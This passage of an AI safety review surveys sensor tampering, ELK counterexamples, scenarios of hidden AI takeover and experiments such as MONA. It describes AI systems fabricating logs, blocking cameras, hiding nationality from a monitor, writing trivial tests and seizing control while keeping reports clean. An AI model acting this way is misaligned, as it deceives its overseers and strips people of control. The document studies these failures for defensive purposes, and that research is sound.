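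Christiano liked the example because it was clean, but he saw it mostly as a way to reason about the worst case and believed there were more realistic counterexamples. The post describes an environment so chaotic that changing the action at step 17 affects which actions are possible at step 140. To tamper at step 140, a system has to prepare much earlier, so changing only the later action may stop the tampering instead of making it visible. Fragility would be a poor sign of tampering, because honest plans in the same environment would be fragile too.

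Covert and visible tampering might also be similar only in a way that people can't recognize. For example, both might exploit the same fact about the camera, but through completely different actuator movements. If people reject every plan that resembles known tampering, the remaining plans may still include covert tampering of this kind.

Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* awarded Dalrymple $5,000 for his idea and required later entrants to address its counterexamples as well. In one, a convincing simulation has replaced the camera and controls, and no further action reveals it. In another, the early steps of undetectable tampering are useless for detectable tampering. Entrants could handle such cases or argue that they were impossible. These rules suited a search for a method with no known counterexamples, but they don't establish how often such cases would arise. Christiano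 thought comparing actions with demonstrable tampering was very important to consider in practice.

### A screen that goes up faster each time

Taylor et al. (2016) suggest making the system's description of the world change slowly, so that a finished fake still resembles the suspicious state just before it. They imagine an AI system that has to put a sandwich in a room. It has a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. People first show it a state $G$ in which there is certainly a sandwich. The system summarizes any state $s$ as a short list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, and scores it by how close it is to $G$:

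$$U(s) = -\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(G) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the system chooses $\phi$ to help it predict future observations. A real sandwich should then score better than a printed picture in front of the camera with a rock on the scale, because moving the camera would reveal the picture. But a delusion box can supply the same observations as a real sandwich whatever the system does next. The system would then predict the same observations in both states, so $\phi$ may give them the same numbers. Taylor et al. see no clear reason for a system to build such a virtual world when making a sandwich is probably easier, but they think it would be more likely to do so if the task were very difficult. Christiano later made the same point about effort.

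Just before entering the virtual world, the system can still turn back and see that there is no sandwich. That state makes different predictions from the state with a real sandwich, so $\phi$ should keep the two apart. If $\phi$ can change only slightly from one moment to the next, the delusion box must be close to the state before it, and therefore far from the real sandwich. For example, if the state just before entry is 10 units from the real sandwich and $\phi$ can move by at most 1 unit per step, the delusion box starts at least 9 units away.

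Taylor et al. present this as an idea that needs more work. One difficulty is that a limit on each step doesn't limit the total change. Over nine more steps in the box, $\phi$ could drift all the way back to the numbers for a real sandwich. The observations would also favor this drift, because from then on they would all be the same as with a real sandwich. The limit might be enough for a fake that has to last only a few steps, but a permanent fake leaves enough time for $\phi$ to drift all the way back.

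Sam Marks applied a similar idea to the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains his proposal with a thief who blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. On the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames, so nobody watching the video can see it happen.

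The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, so an honest reporter gives almost the same answers about both. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts but says the diamond is safe after the tenth. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little.

Applying this penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed. The most direct way is to compare the predictor's internal activations. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and then adding the word "not" would change its activations only slightly, even when it represented a large change in the vault. An honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty could favour the human simulator instead.

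Developers might try to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but the world isn't always smooth. If someone throws a ball slightly harder, it may clear a wall instead of bouncing back, and end up somewhere completely different a few seconds later. When the Alignment Research Center announced the contest results, it had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems. Marks's proposal was one of 32 that won prizes, out of 197 received.

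The method also needs a series of attempts that gradually become invisible. A thief can raise a screen at any speed, so some versions are slow enough for people to recognize. The plan with the hash has no slower version, because any change to its actions stops it from working.

### Hardening the sensors

If faking is worthwhile only when it takes less effort than honest work, people could try to keep it harder. ARC considers this approach in its post on distinguishing mechanisms. Developers would install many overlapping sensors, study how each could fail and have people try to fool them. In the earlier illustration, raising the effort needed for faking from 150 to 400 would raise the difficulty at which faking becomes easier than honest work from 75 to 200.

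Cryptography might help. In the comments under that post, one reader proposed putting a security tag inside the diamond. The tag would contain a secret code and continuously prove to the camera that it had the code, without revealing it. To fake the feed, a thief would have to extract the code or redirect the signal in the time between two frames. Christiano thought such methods could plausibly protect sensors even against attackers far more capable than people. He saw the tag as the weak point, because its sensors would have to detect an attack in time to destroy the code.

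Developers may not need to detect every attack as it happens, either. ARC suggests that people and AI assistants could review a system's recorded actions and reject anything that might be tampering, even without proof. They could be especially strict about attempts to build or instruct other AI systems, since many of the most worrying plans rely on a successor to do the tampering. People wouldn't have to match the abilities of the system planning the tampering on their own, because their AI assistants would help.

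A more modest aim would be to ensure that nobody can tamper with the sensors by accident. If random actions can't do it, and even sensible attempts at the task are very unlikely to, then whatever proposes a working plan for tampering is probably aiming to tamper, and people could try to detect that aim. One difficulty is that a very simple plan always exists, which is to build another agent to do the tampering. That agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so the same detection method might work on it. ARC considers both parts of this approach challenging, and detecting the aim also depends on whether the system still distinguishes tampering from success.

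ARC has two main objections to relying on hardened sensors. One is that if a sensor reading is whatever eventually ends up in a dataset in some data centre, a system could ignore the cameras and alter the dataset afterwards. Even excellent sensors wouldn't make faking difficult then, because the system could erase whatever they had recorded.

The other objection is that hardening leaves the incentive to tamper in place. Only the physical difficulty would stop the most capable systems from doing it. ARC worries that such a world would be unstable, and that one mistaken assumption or unexpected shock could upset it.

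Repeated improvements could even make the danger harder to notice. If developers strengthen the sensors each time they discover a fake, their systems may work well for a long time, until a task is difficult enough or a system capable enough that faking becomes the easier option again. In the illustration, every task below $d = 200$ would go well, so developers would not learn from them that the limit was 200. Above that limit, a crude fake might still alert developers, but a permanent one would look like another success.

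## Takeovers that nobody notices

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world and people can't take it back. This is the largest harm that a faked camera feed might hide. Researchers have published several detailed accounts of how it could happen, which differ in who fails to notice, for how long and why. In most of them, people eventually find out, but too late to do anything about it.

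### The point of no return

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the day to worry about is the day people lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk, which may come years before AI systems are visibly in charge. He gives three examples. In the first, a company still keeps its superhuman system confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and competitors will soon release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition to slowing down is too strong. In the third, AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

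Concealment is only one way to reach the point of no return. No AI system has to hide anything in these examples. Everyone might know about the confined system and still be unable to stop what comes next.

Kokotajlo adds that people may lose their influence gradually, and that this may already have begun. If so, "point of no return" is a simplification, because no single day marks it. The term is still useful here because hiding something until a certain stage is very different from hiding it forever.

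### Alex and the made-up records

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, considers what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent an AI takeover. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance, until Alex can do scientific research on its own. She assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can and takes only the obvious precautions, such as testing Alex in everyday situations and penalizing behavior that looks bad.

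Alex understands that it is in training and knows a lot about its evaluators. Because they make mistakes, it sometimes gets more reward by telling them what they want to hear. Alex therefore learns what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means behaving well as far as its evaluators can tell and deceiving them when that gets more reward. Even if Magma removed every opportunity to gain reward by deception, training still wouldn't favour honesty, because honesty would only get the same reward as playing the game.

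This does limited damage in the laboratory. But Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to work, partly on research that makes Alex faster and more numerous. The company's researchers soon understand about as much as someone from 1700 would from watching a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex for crude signs of success, such as rising profits.

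Christiano's recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives some reasons why people might lose track like this. AI systems think quickly, there are very many of them, and each may have seen far more data about its field than any person has. Developers today often have to understand a field well before they can use AI in it, but AI may take over that work too.

Eventually Alex can expect more reward from seizing control than from pleasing people. Cotra points out that its next step depends on what exactly it has learned to pursue:

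- If Alex cares about the number recorded in a data centre, it can seize the data centre, change the number and defend the building.
- If it cares about certain people entering high scores, it can take them hostage.
- If it cares about people believing that it does good work, it can take control of everything they see. When they ask for logs or bug reports, it shows them impressive records that it has made up. It could also change their beliefs directly, for instance with drugs or brain surgery.

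Alex has a reason to keep deceiving people after the takeover only in the last case. In the first case, people outside the data centre may know exactly what has happened.

### Good news forever

In a 2021 story by Christiano, a long series of sensible precautions leads naturally to a permanent fake. AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and people judge them by results because they can't follow the details. Some of these systems fail early on. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting its communications so that everything seems fine.

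People notice these failures and respond well, penalizing any success that later turns out to be a fraud, auditing the auditors and installing many more cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that might look suspicious a year later, and life improves for almost everyone. But machines now build the cameras, carry the messages and enforce the rules, and they aim to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. Some AI systems are meant to warn people about hidden dangers, but they always find something alarming, so people can no longer tell their true warnings from false ones.

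In the end, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The reports never show this. People aren't necessarily fooled, since by then they are dead or powerless, but the records that determine the scores stay false permanently.

Christiano didn't consider this the most likely outcome. He assumed that AI is harder to align than he expected and that society handles it more competently than he expected. In a more careless society, fraud and theft by AI systems would cause chaos much earlier, and no system would need a perfect fake. In the story, people keep blocking the easier ways to cheat until faking everything is the only one left, much as later checks on the software installer favoured the most durable concealment.

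*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two other ways people might lose control. One arises because some goals are much easier to measure than others. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. AI systems become very good at the measurable goals. Eventually, police forces create a false sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures, and advisers manipulate investors who want to improve the world into thinking they have done so.

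Many people in this scenario sense that something is wrong, and some demand reform. But experts disagree in good faith, because people are getting richer and the AI systems' behaviour looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Most people may never agree that things have gone wrong. Some of the evidence is visible, but people can't agree on what it means before they lose the power to act.

In the other scenario, AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful and seem harmless as long as that is the best way to gain it. Once people depend on automation so much that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together, the AI systems have less reason to cooperate. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a series of failures that cause a lot of obvious destruction. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and immediately notice that nobody carries it out, but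 their attempts to respond may fail in the same way.

### Institutions that keep their form

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover that no AI system has to plan. It argues that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because these institutions can't function without human work. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to paying for labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI systems do most of the work, much of the pressure on institutions to serve people disappears. States funded mainly by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

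Institutions might look the same from outside, or even better. People still vote, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards still meet, but they need more AI to review decisions they can't follow. There is less crime and more economic growth, although a growing part of the economy produces things that no person uses. The state can predict and prevent protests. Each AI system may be doing exactly what its user asked.

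A takeover that nobody notices amounts to a covert replacement of institutions. An election in which voters decide can produce the same photographs and the same result as one in which they merely approve what would have happened anyway. The difference is what would have happened if the voters had wanted something else. People can test this by seeing whether policy changes when they change their minds, but only if AI systems haven't also shaped what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think such influence is a real danger because AI systems may produce and select much of the culture people get their opinions from.

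Even so, this harm can be detected. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture still comes from people. A world where people are losing influence would look different on all three measures from one where they are keeping it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that noticing a takeover may not be enough to stop it. If a government tries to protect workers, companies that profit from replacing them can use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. If the government instead gives people a share of the profits from AI, they come to depend on the government just when it no longer needs their taxes. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compares this to what happened to the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned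 the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and they could see it happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

### Who stays fooled, and for how long

| Scenario | Who fails to notice | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: Alex wants people to think well of it | Everyone still alive | Forever, because Alex controls what they see |
| Cotra: Alex wants a high recorded score, or something unrelated | Magma's researchers | Until Alex can no longer be stopped |
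| Christiano's 2021 story | Anyone who relies on the reports | The reports stay clean forever, but people may notice once they are powerless |
| *What failure looks like*: measurable goals | Many people, though others suspect something | Until people have lost their influence |
| *What failure looks like*: influence-seeking systems | The people who rely on them | Until the systems stop cooperating |
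| Kulveit and colleagues | Some people, while others notice and fail to stop it | Until it is too late, if at all |

Only one row requires living people to stay deceived forever. In the others, people can eventually find out, but it makes no difference. A harm can also stay undiscovered without any system maintaining a fake if everyone is dead or the survivors no longer have access to the evidence.

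Even if a permanent fake is practically impossible in a world like the present one, a takeover can still have a good chance of escaping notice for as long as it needs to. Suppose the point of no return is three years away and the risk of exposure is 1 percent every month. The takeover then has about a 70 percent chance of staying hidden long enough. If that monthly risk never fell, the takeover would have no chance of staying hidden forever, as with the faked camera feed.

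The risk also doesn't have to stay the same after the takeover. The probability of permanent concealment is

$$P_{\text{forever}} = P \times Q$$

where $P$ is the probability that the plan stays hidden until the point of no return, and $Q$ is the probability that nobody ever exposes it afterwards. The risk of exposure is hard to bring down while other people can build new instruments and walk into the room. Bringing it down is much easier for a system that controls the sensors and the factories that make them. If $P$ is 70 percent and $Q$ is 90 percent, the overall chance is 63 percent. Most of the difficulty then lies in the first three years, and continued concealment is cheap.

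But a system won't necessarily continue the deception just because doing so takes little effort. Alex would have a reason to continue if its goal were for people to believe that it was doing well. If its goal were only to control a data centre, it could stop the deception once nobody could take the data centre back. Deceiving living people forever therefore requires both a successful takeover and a goal that depends on what people see or believe. The second requirement makes it less likely than a takeover in general, but people wouldn't necessarily discover the deception if it happened.

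### Two reasons to hide

A concealed takeover could happen in two ways. Training may reward outcomes that look good, so that a system learns to pursue good appearances and eventually finds that taking control is the best way to secure them. Or the system may have some other goal and hide it because people would otherwise interfere.

In the first route, developers reward small deceptions that they fail to notice during training. They never reward a takeover itself, since a successful one would end their control over the training. A takeover would therefore require the system to extend what it has learned to a situation it has never been in. Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalizing well, because it would go on maximizing reward as before, only with more options. Better generalization, which solves many ordinary safety problems, would make this one worse.

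On the second route, the gap in oversight hides the goal rather than creating it. A system that wants to help people and one that wants something else may both decide to maximize reward for now, and would then get the same training scores. Cotra accepts that a drive to be helpful would have earned reward early in training, when the system couldn't yet plan a deception. But so would many other drives, such as one to finish tasks quickly. *What failure looks like* is slightly more hopeful. Because training changes a system gradually, it may instil roughly the right goals before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from hiding other ones.

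Cotra thinks that either route would lead to a takeover. Christiano's 2021 story relies entirely on the first route, and he considered this one of the least realistic parts of the story. His scenario about measurable goals also relies on the first route, although the pressure comes from companies and agencies as well as from training. The scenario with influence-seeking systems relies on the second route. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues relies on neither, because competition alone can favour institutions that depend less on people.

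On the first route, better sensors change which outcomes score well, so they can remove the incentive for any fake they would expose. On the second, a system only has to behave well until people can't correct it, and after that the sensor readings don't matter. Christiano therefore thought that extra sensors would help much less against a system with other goals, but that there might be more technical ways to prevent such goals from arising.

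The same distinction affects whether the risk of later discovery deters a system. In her *Appendices*, Cotra considers whether Alex might edit the log of its actions before evaluators see it, for instance to correct a prediction that turned out wrong. If anyone found out, Alex would probably receive a large negative reward. That prospect could deter Alex if it cares about the long term, but not if it only wants reward now. However, a system that cares about the long term is also patient enough to wait until nobody can punish it.

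### Whether growing failures would give it away

In 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak objected to the idea that people would get only one chance to discover a misaligned system. He was responding to a thought experiment about testing whether a co-worker named Bob would make a safe dictator by putting him in charge of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople could still remove him, so his behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

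Barak pointed out that nobody will go straight from a test to a dictatorship. There will be many generations of Bobs, and people will give them the work of an intern, then a senior employee, then a manager or a mayor. For a takeover to go unnoticed, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thought people were much more likely to see many failures of increasing size. They might explain these failures away and still end up in a very bad situation, but they would have had many chances to respond.

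Suppose AI systems have 100 occasions on which they might reveal their intentions, and a 95 percent chance of hiding them each time. If the occasions are independent, the chance that they stay hidden throughout is only 0.6 percent. To raise that to 50 percent, the systems would need a 99.3 percent chance of success on each occasion.

This is a strong argument against a takeover without any warning. It is weaker if a system waits, because a system that makes no attempt has much less to hide. Cotra notes that developers could stage fake opportunities for a takeover, but a capable system might look for evidence that is too hard for them to fake. For example, it could wait until someone factors an extremely large number, a suggestion she credits to Christiano. But a system that expects developers to replace it with a more powerful one might attempt a takeover even with a 10 percent chance of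 success, and would then probably fail in public.

Barak's argument also doesn't rule out most of the published scenarios, because they contain early failures too. In Christiano's 2021 story, people discover fraud and false reports, and fix them. The disagreement is about what happens after people catch these failures. Cotra expects that if Magma catches Alex trying to break its security and penalizes it, Alex will become more patient. Researchers would then see fewer signs of danger, but the danger would remain. *What failure looks like* adds that if people are good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would convince everyone to act.

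Other critics of Barak's view described how this could happen at a company. The company notices a problem but invests too little in solving it. When the problem starts to affect products, the company can't stop using its model while researchers look for a real solution, so it applies a partial fix that makes the problem rarer and harder to detect. It then builds a more capable model and repeats the process. A falling failure rate could therefore mean either that the systems are getting safer or that they are getting better at hiding the problem. Cotra expects optimists and pessimists to keep drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

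So Barak is probably right that there would be signs, but they help only if people treat them as evidence about the underlying cause, not just as faults to remove. His argument would be most reassuring if developers kept some of their tests out of training, like the hidden microphone in the vault.

### Whether society would sit still

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociological objection to gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has rarely happened in history. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, but in his view a growing threat also produces resistance.

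Jedlička mainly argues that people respond to what they believe about a situation. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound before. Similarly, people may react to the approach of powerful AI long before it arrives. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks that the most serious disruptions may come from it as well as from the technology itself. AI development could then split into several paths, slow down or reverse.

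This makes it much less plausible that nobody would notice or object. But Kulveit and colleagues allow for objections. They argue that those who resist will lose to those who don't. For example, a company that insists on human decisions may lose to a faster competitor. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest where people can coordinate, for instance through laws that bind all companies at once, and it applies only before the point of no return.

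The bank example can also support the opposite conclusion. If people respond to their beliefs rather than the facts, they may stay calm while a real danger grows. An AI system that can influence those beliefs wouldn't have to hide every fact, because it could be enough to keep people from agreeing on what the facts mean.

### Whether competitors would replace self-serving systems

Another objection is that if AI systems were visibly gaining money and power for themselves, people could train competing systems that don't take a cut. Unlike human workers, AI systems are easy to copy, so competition should push their share down to little more than the price of the computers they run on.

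One reply is that perfect alignment may be impossible, and people may accept slightly self-serving systems because the benefits are so large. Small losses of control can add up: if people lose 1 percent of their remaining control each year, they have about 37 percent left after one century and 5 percent after three centuries. AI systems might also gain legal rights, after which people couldn't simply replace them.

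Defenders of the market argument expect something closer to a one-time loss. If people give up 10 percent of their control once and then use mostly trustworthy systems to improve the next ones, they keep the other 90 percent. The outcome depends on whether each generation of AI helps people correct the errors of the last. People would also have a strong financial incentive to prevent a continuing loss.

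The market argument is convincing for systems that visibly take a cut, but weak for systems that hide it. Buyers can only choose between products based on what they can observe, so competition is itself a form of observation-based oversight. It removes systems that take a cut openly, but it favours those that take one where nobody looks over those that give up performance to be honest.

### Whether a system could hide a takeover without meaning to

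The deceptive systems discussed so far hide something because they have learned that hiding it benefits them. Wentworth (2022), in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, argues that an AI system might kill everyone without thinking about it. People drove the Hawaii chaff flower to extinction by building things nearby without considering the plant. If an AI system harmed people in the same way, an overseer who could read all its thoughts would find no plan to kill anyone.

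In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that people will be trying to notice whether an AI system is gaining power. If they fail, he said, the most obvious explanation is that the system is trying to stop them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they will see. He accepted that a powerful enough system might ignore people's resistance, as someone building a house can ignore an ant colony, but he considered this much less likely than a takeover that involves deliberate deception.

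Wentworth thought the necessary gap in ability was quite small. He imagined himself in a political dispute against a few dozen people who don't understand how the bureaucracy works. They might hold a small protest, while he would find and talk to the one or two officials who actually make the decision. He wouldn't need to deceive the protesters, because they wouldn't be watching those officials.

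Shlegeris suggested asking the system every five minutes whether it was going to disempower people. Before it became powerful enough to do so, it would surely become able to answer correctly, so a wrong answer after that would probably be deliberate. Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to train a system to answer such questions from its own knowledge. It might instead produce the kind of text that usually follows the question, and people would deceive themselves by treating that text as a report of what the system knows. Ramana Kumar noted that ELK is meant to solve this problem.

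Another commenter proposed rewarding an AI critic whenever its criticism makes people unhappy with a plan. Developers can measure that unhappiness, but he recognized that the critic might learn to make good plans look bad too. The watchdogs in Christiano's 2021 story fail in the same way.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, made probably the best argument against unintended concealment. While people can still turn a system off, many of the easiest plans would fail because they would reveal what the system was doing. For example, people would become suspicious if it asked for more resources. If the system consistently avoids such plans and chooses more laborious ones that people don't notice, either it reasons about being discovered or its habits come from earlier training in which discovery led to failure. Overseers would then have a chance to notice this during training. Shah was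 more sympathetic to Wentworth's view in cases where the system had already escaped to computers that nobody supervises.

Under his second possibility, a system could conceal harm without planning to. Overseers who reject whatever looks harmful could shape a system's habits much as the SmartVault's search procedure filters its plans, without giving the system a reason to think about deception. But this filter only reflects harms that overseers have caught before. It could plausibly produce a factory that pollutes where nobody measures. It is much less likely to produce a complete takeover by accident, because a takeover involves many steps that people are actively looking for, and most of those steps don't closely resemble anything in training.

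## Trained systems that hide failures from their evaluators

Experiments on concealment involve two observers. One is the training evaluator, which is the person, program or model that gives the reward. The other is the experimenter, who has better evidence, such as an answer key or the full state of a simulated world. A harm appears in the results only if the evaluator missed it and the experimenter found it, so no experiment can produce an example of a harm that can never be detected.

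A cheat that the evaluator misses gets the same reward as one that nobody could ever notice, because the reward depends only on what the evaluator observes. Experiments can therefore test whether training rewards concealment and whether systems learn it. They provide much less evidence about how hard it is to hide something from everyone, because experimenters usually choose an evaluator that is easy to fool.

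### A box in front of the camera

The experiment closest to the vault is a small computer game in which an agent can block a camera. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the game to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with the training method it introduces, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The agent and two boxes start on a grid, usually four squares by four, with a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row looks along the row towards the hole. The agent's job is to push one box into the hole, and the round ends when the camera sees a box go in.

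The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and a round lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so their own measure counts the first box as 1 and the second as −1, but the agent never receives that score. They rely on the camera to end the round before a second box goes in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other one in unseen and then score again.

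The reward for a second box equals the total penalty for 100 steps. No round lasts 100 steps, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever it has time to push in both boxes.

Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best behaviour for different planning horizons, meaning the number of steps whose rewards the calculation counts. With a one-step horizon (which is MONA) and accurate guidance from the overseer, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When they trained neural networks by trial and error, ordinary training again led the agent to block the camera and MONA led to the intended behaviour, averaged over ten runs of each method.

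In another experiment, MONA training started from a network that always blocked the camera. The network stopped doing this after about as many training steps as an untrained network needed to learn the task. So MONA can remove camera-blocking that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### Approval before the outcome is known

To decide how strongly to encourage an action, ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the reward for that action and all the rewards that follow, sometimes giving later ones less weight:

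$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Moving a box in front of the camera earns nothing in itself, but this sum gives it credit for the extra box later. MONA counts only

$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

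Suppose the agent can push one box into the hole in 6 steps, or block the camera and push in two boxes in 15. If its first move is towards blocking the camera, it would need another 9 steps to get just one box into the hole. An overseer who has only the intended task in mind would then value the rest of the round at 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, compared with 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 after a first move towards pushing in one box. Either first move also incurs an immediate penalty of 0.01.

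| First move | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole with one box | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Towards blocking the camera | 1.85 | 0.90 |

The overseer marks the move down because it is a detour, and can do so without noticing that the box is about to block the camera. When a plan works for reasons people don't understand, the steps that prepare for it tend to look like detours or mistakes, so MONA gives the agent no reason to learn them. If the agent happens to block the camera anyway, the second box still earns its point, but MONA credits only the final push.

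Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a diagram in which arrows lead from the agent's action to everything it influences. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state of the world. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so no such path runs through a later state.

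The proof doesn't mention detection, and it holds however long a deception lasts, even if it is permanent, because training never uses the later observations that the deception would corrupt. The installer's overseer had to find at least some hidden failures before a penalty could deter them. MONA doesn't need a penalty because it removes the reward for preparing such a failure.

The game was a favourable test in that the simulated overseer's approval was based on the best plan. It came from a computed policy that does the task perfectly with one box. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent performed the intended behaviour less consistently, which is unsurprising if good and bad moves differ by as little as the 0.04 in the illustration. A somewhat longer horizon helped, and even with large errors they could find one long enough for the agent to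 do the task well but too short for it to learn the trick. But they could check for the trick when choosing the horizon, whereas developers who couldn't detect it would have to guess which horizon was safe.

### Loan summaries that carried more than they stated

In a second experiment, a language model agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to summarize invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality. A separate model read each summary and penalized any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone, and received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

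In the experiment, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Agents with ordinary training scored higher than this while receiving almost no penalties, because the tone of their summaries had come to depend on nationality. To confirm this, the experimenters changed only the nationality in an application, and the agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

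The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still conveyed nationality only indirectly. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Ordinary training encouraged the agent to pass the information on, and the existing tendency may have led it to do so indirectly. This is still a problem for oversight because the monitor missed the information either way, but it is weaker evidence that penalties teach systems to hide information.

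The benefit of MONA can easily disappear, as a further variant of the experiment shows. The experimenters gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality, because summaries that did so led the fixed copy to better decisions. To prevent this, approval has to reflect whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, since approval based on how things turned out rewards outcomes again.

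The same thing can happen when an overseer relies on predicted outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how useful a summary will be. Traders might notice information hidden in the summary and bet on a high score without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve of the hidden information without knowing it was there.

### The price of short-sightedness

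MONA almost always earns less of the reward that developers measure, because it doesn't try to maximize the total, but earning less isn't always a loss. In a third experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test was an already sorted list, and the program returned its input unchanged. This agent scored better than MONA on the agents' own tests but worse on a separate set the experimenters had held back.

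MONA's main drawback is that an agent may not learn a good strategy if no overseer would have seen why it was good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, because the overseer would have disapproved. But the method isn't limited to copying people. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point on, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

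Requiring an overseer to approve steps in advance could make the SmartVault much less effective. Many of its best plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the overseer would reject them along with the dangerous ones. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, but think it should be developed before systems become capable enough to need it.

MONA also leaves several routes to concealment open, the most important of which is a harmful action that needs only one step. If the vault's system submits thousands of motor commands for approval at once, the whole theft counts as a single step. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for people to judge. In a version of the game where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without learning to cheat. This suggests that steps can be longer when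 cheating takes more preparation, but nobody knows in advance how much preparation an unknown trick would take.

The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, such as by describing a bad step attractively. It might also stumble on a long deception if each step happened to look good. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely, because long-term tricks that make bad outcomes look good are hard to find without aiming for them. A system that already has some other goal may still plan to achieve it, because MONA removes the reward for long-term deception but not the ability. MONA therefore doesn't rule out one of the two routes to a hidden takeover, in which a system conceals its goals until nobody can stop it.

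### Convincing answers and their later consequences

A persuasive wrong answer takes only one step, so MONA doesn't discourage it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used an imperfect reward to train models to answer questions and write programs. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in people's judgement and became persuasive even when they were wrong, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

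They then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, nothing in the training improved the explanations, so people found the reasons unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. An overseer who chose between the two models by approval could therefore have picked the less accurate one.

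Anyone with the answer key could easily find the errors in that experiment, but many real mistakes come to light when somebody acts on the advice and it goes wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train AI systems on ratings that people give after seeing a simulation of what would happen next, rather than straight after reading the answer. They tested this on three tasks in which an AI system acts as a consultant, and in experiments with people. It led to advice that served people significantly better than training on immediate ratings did, and people stayed highly satisfied with the advice.

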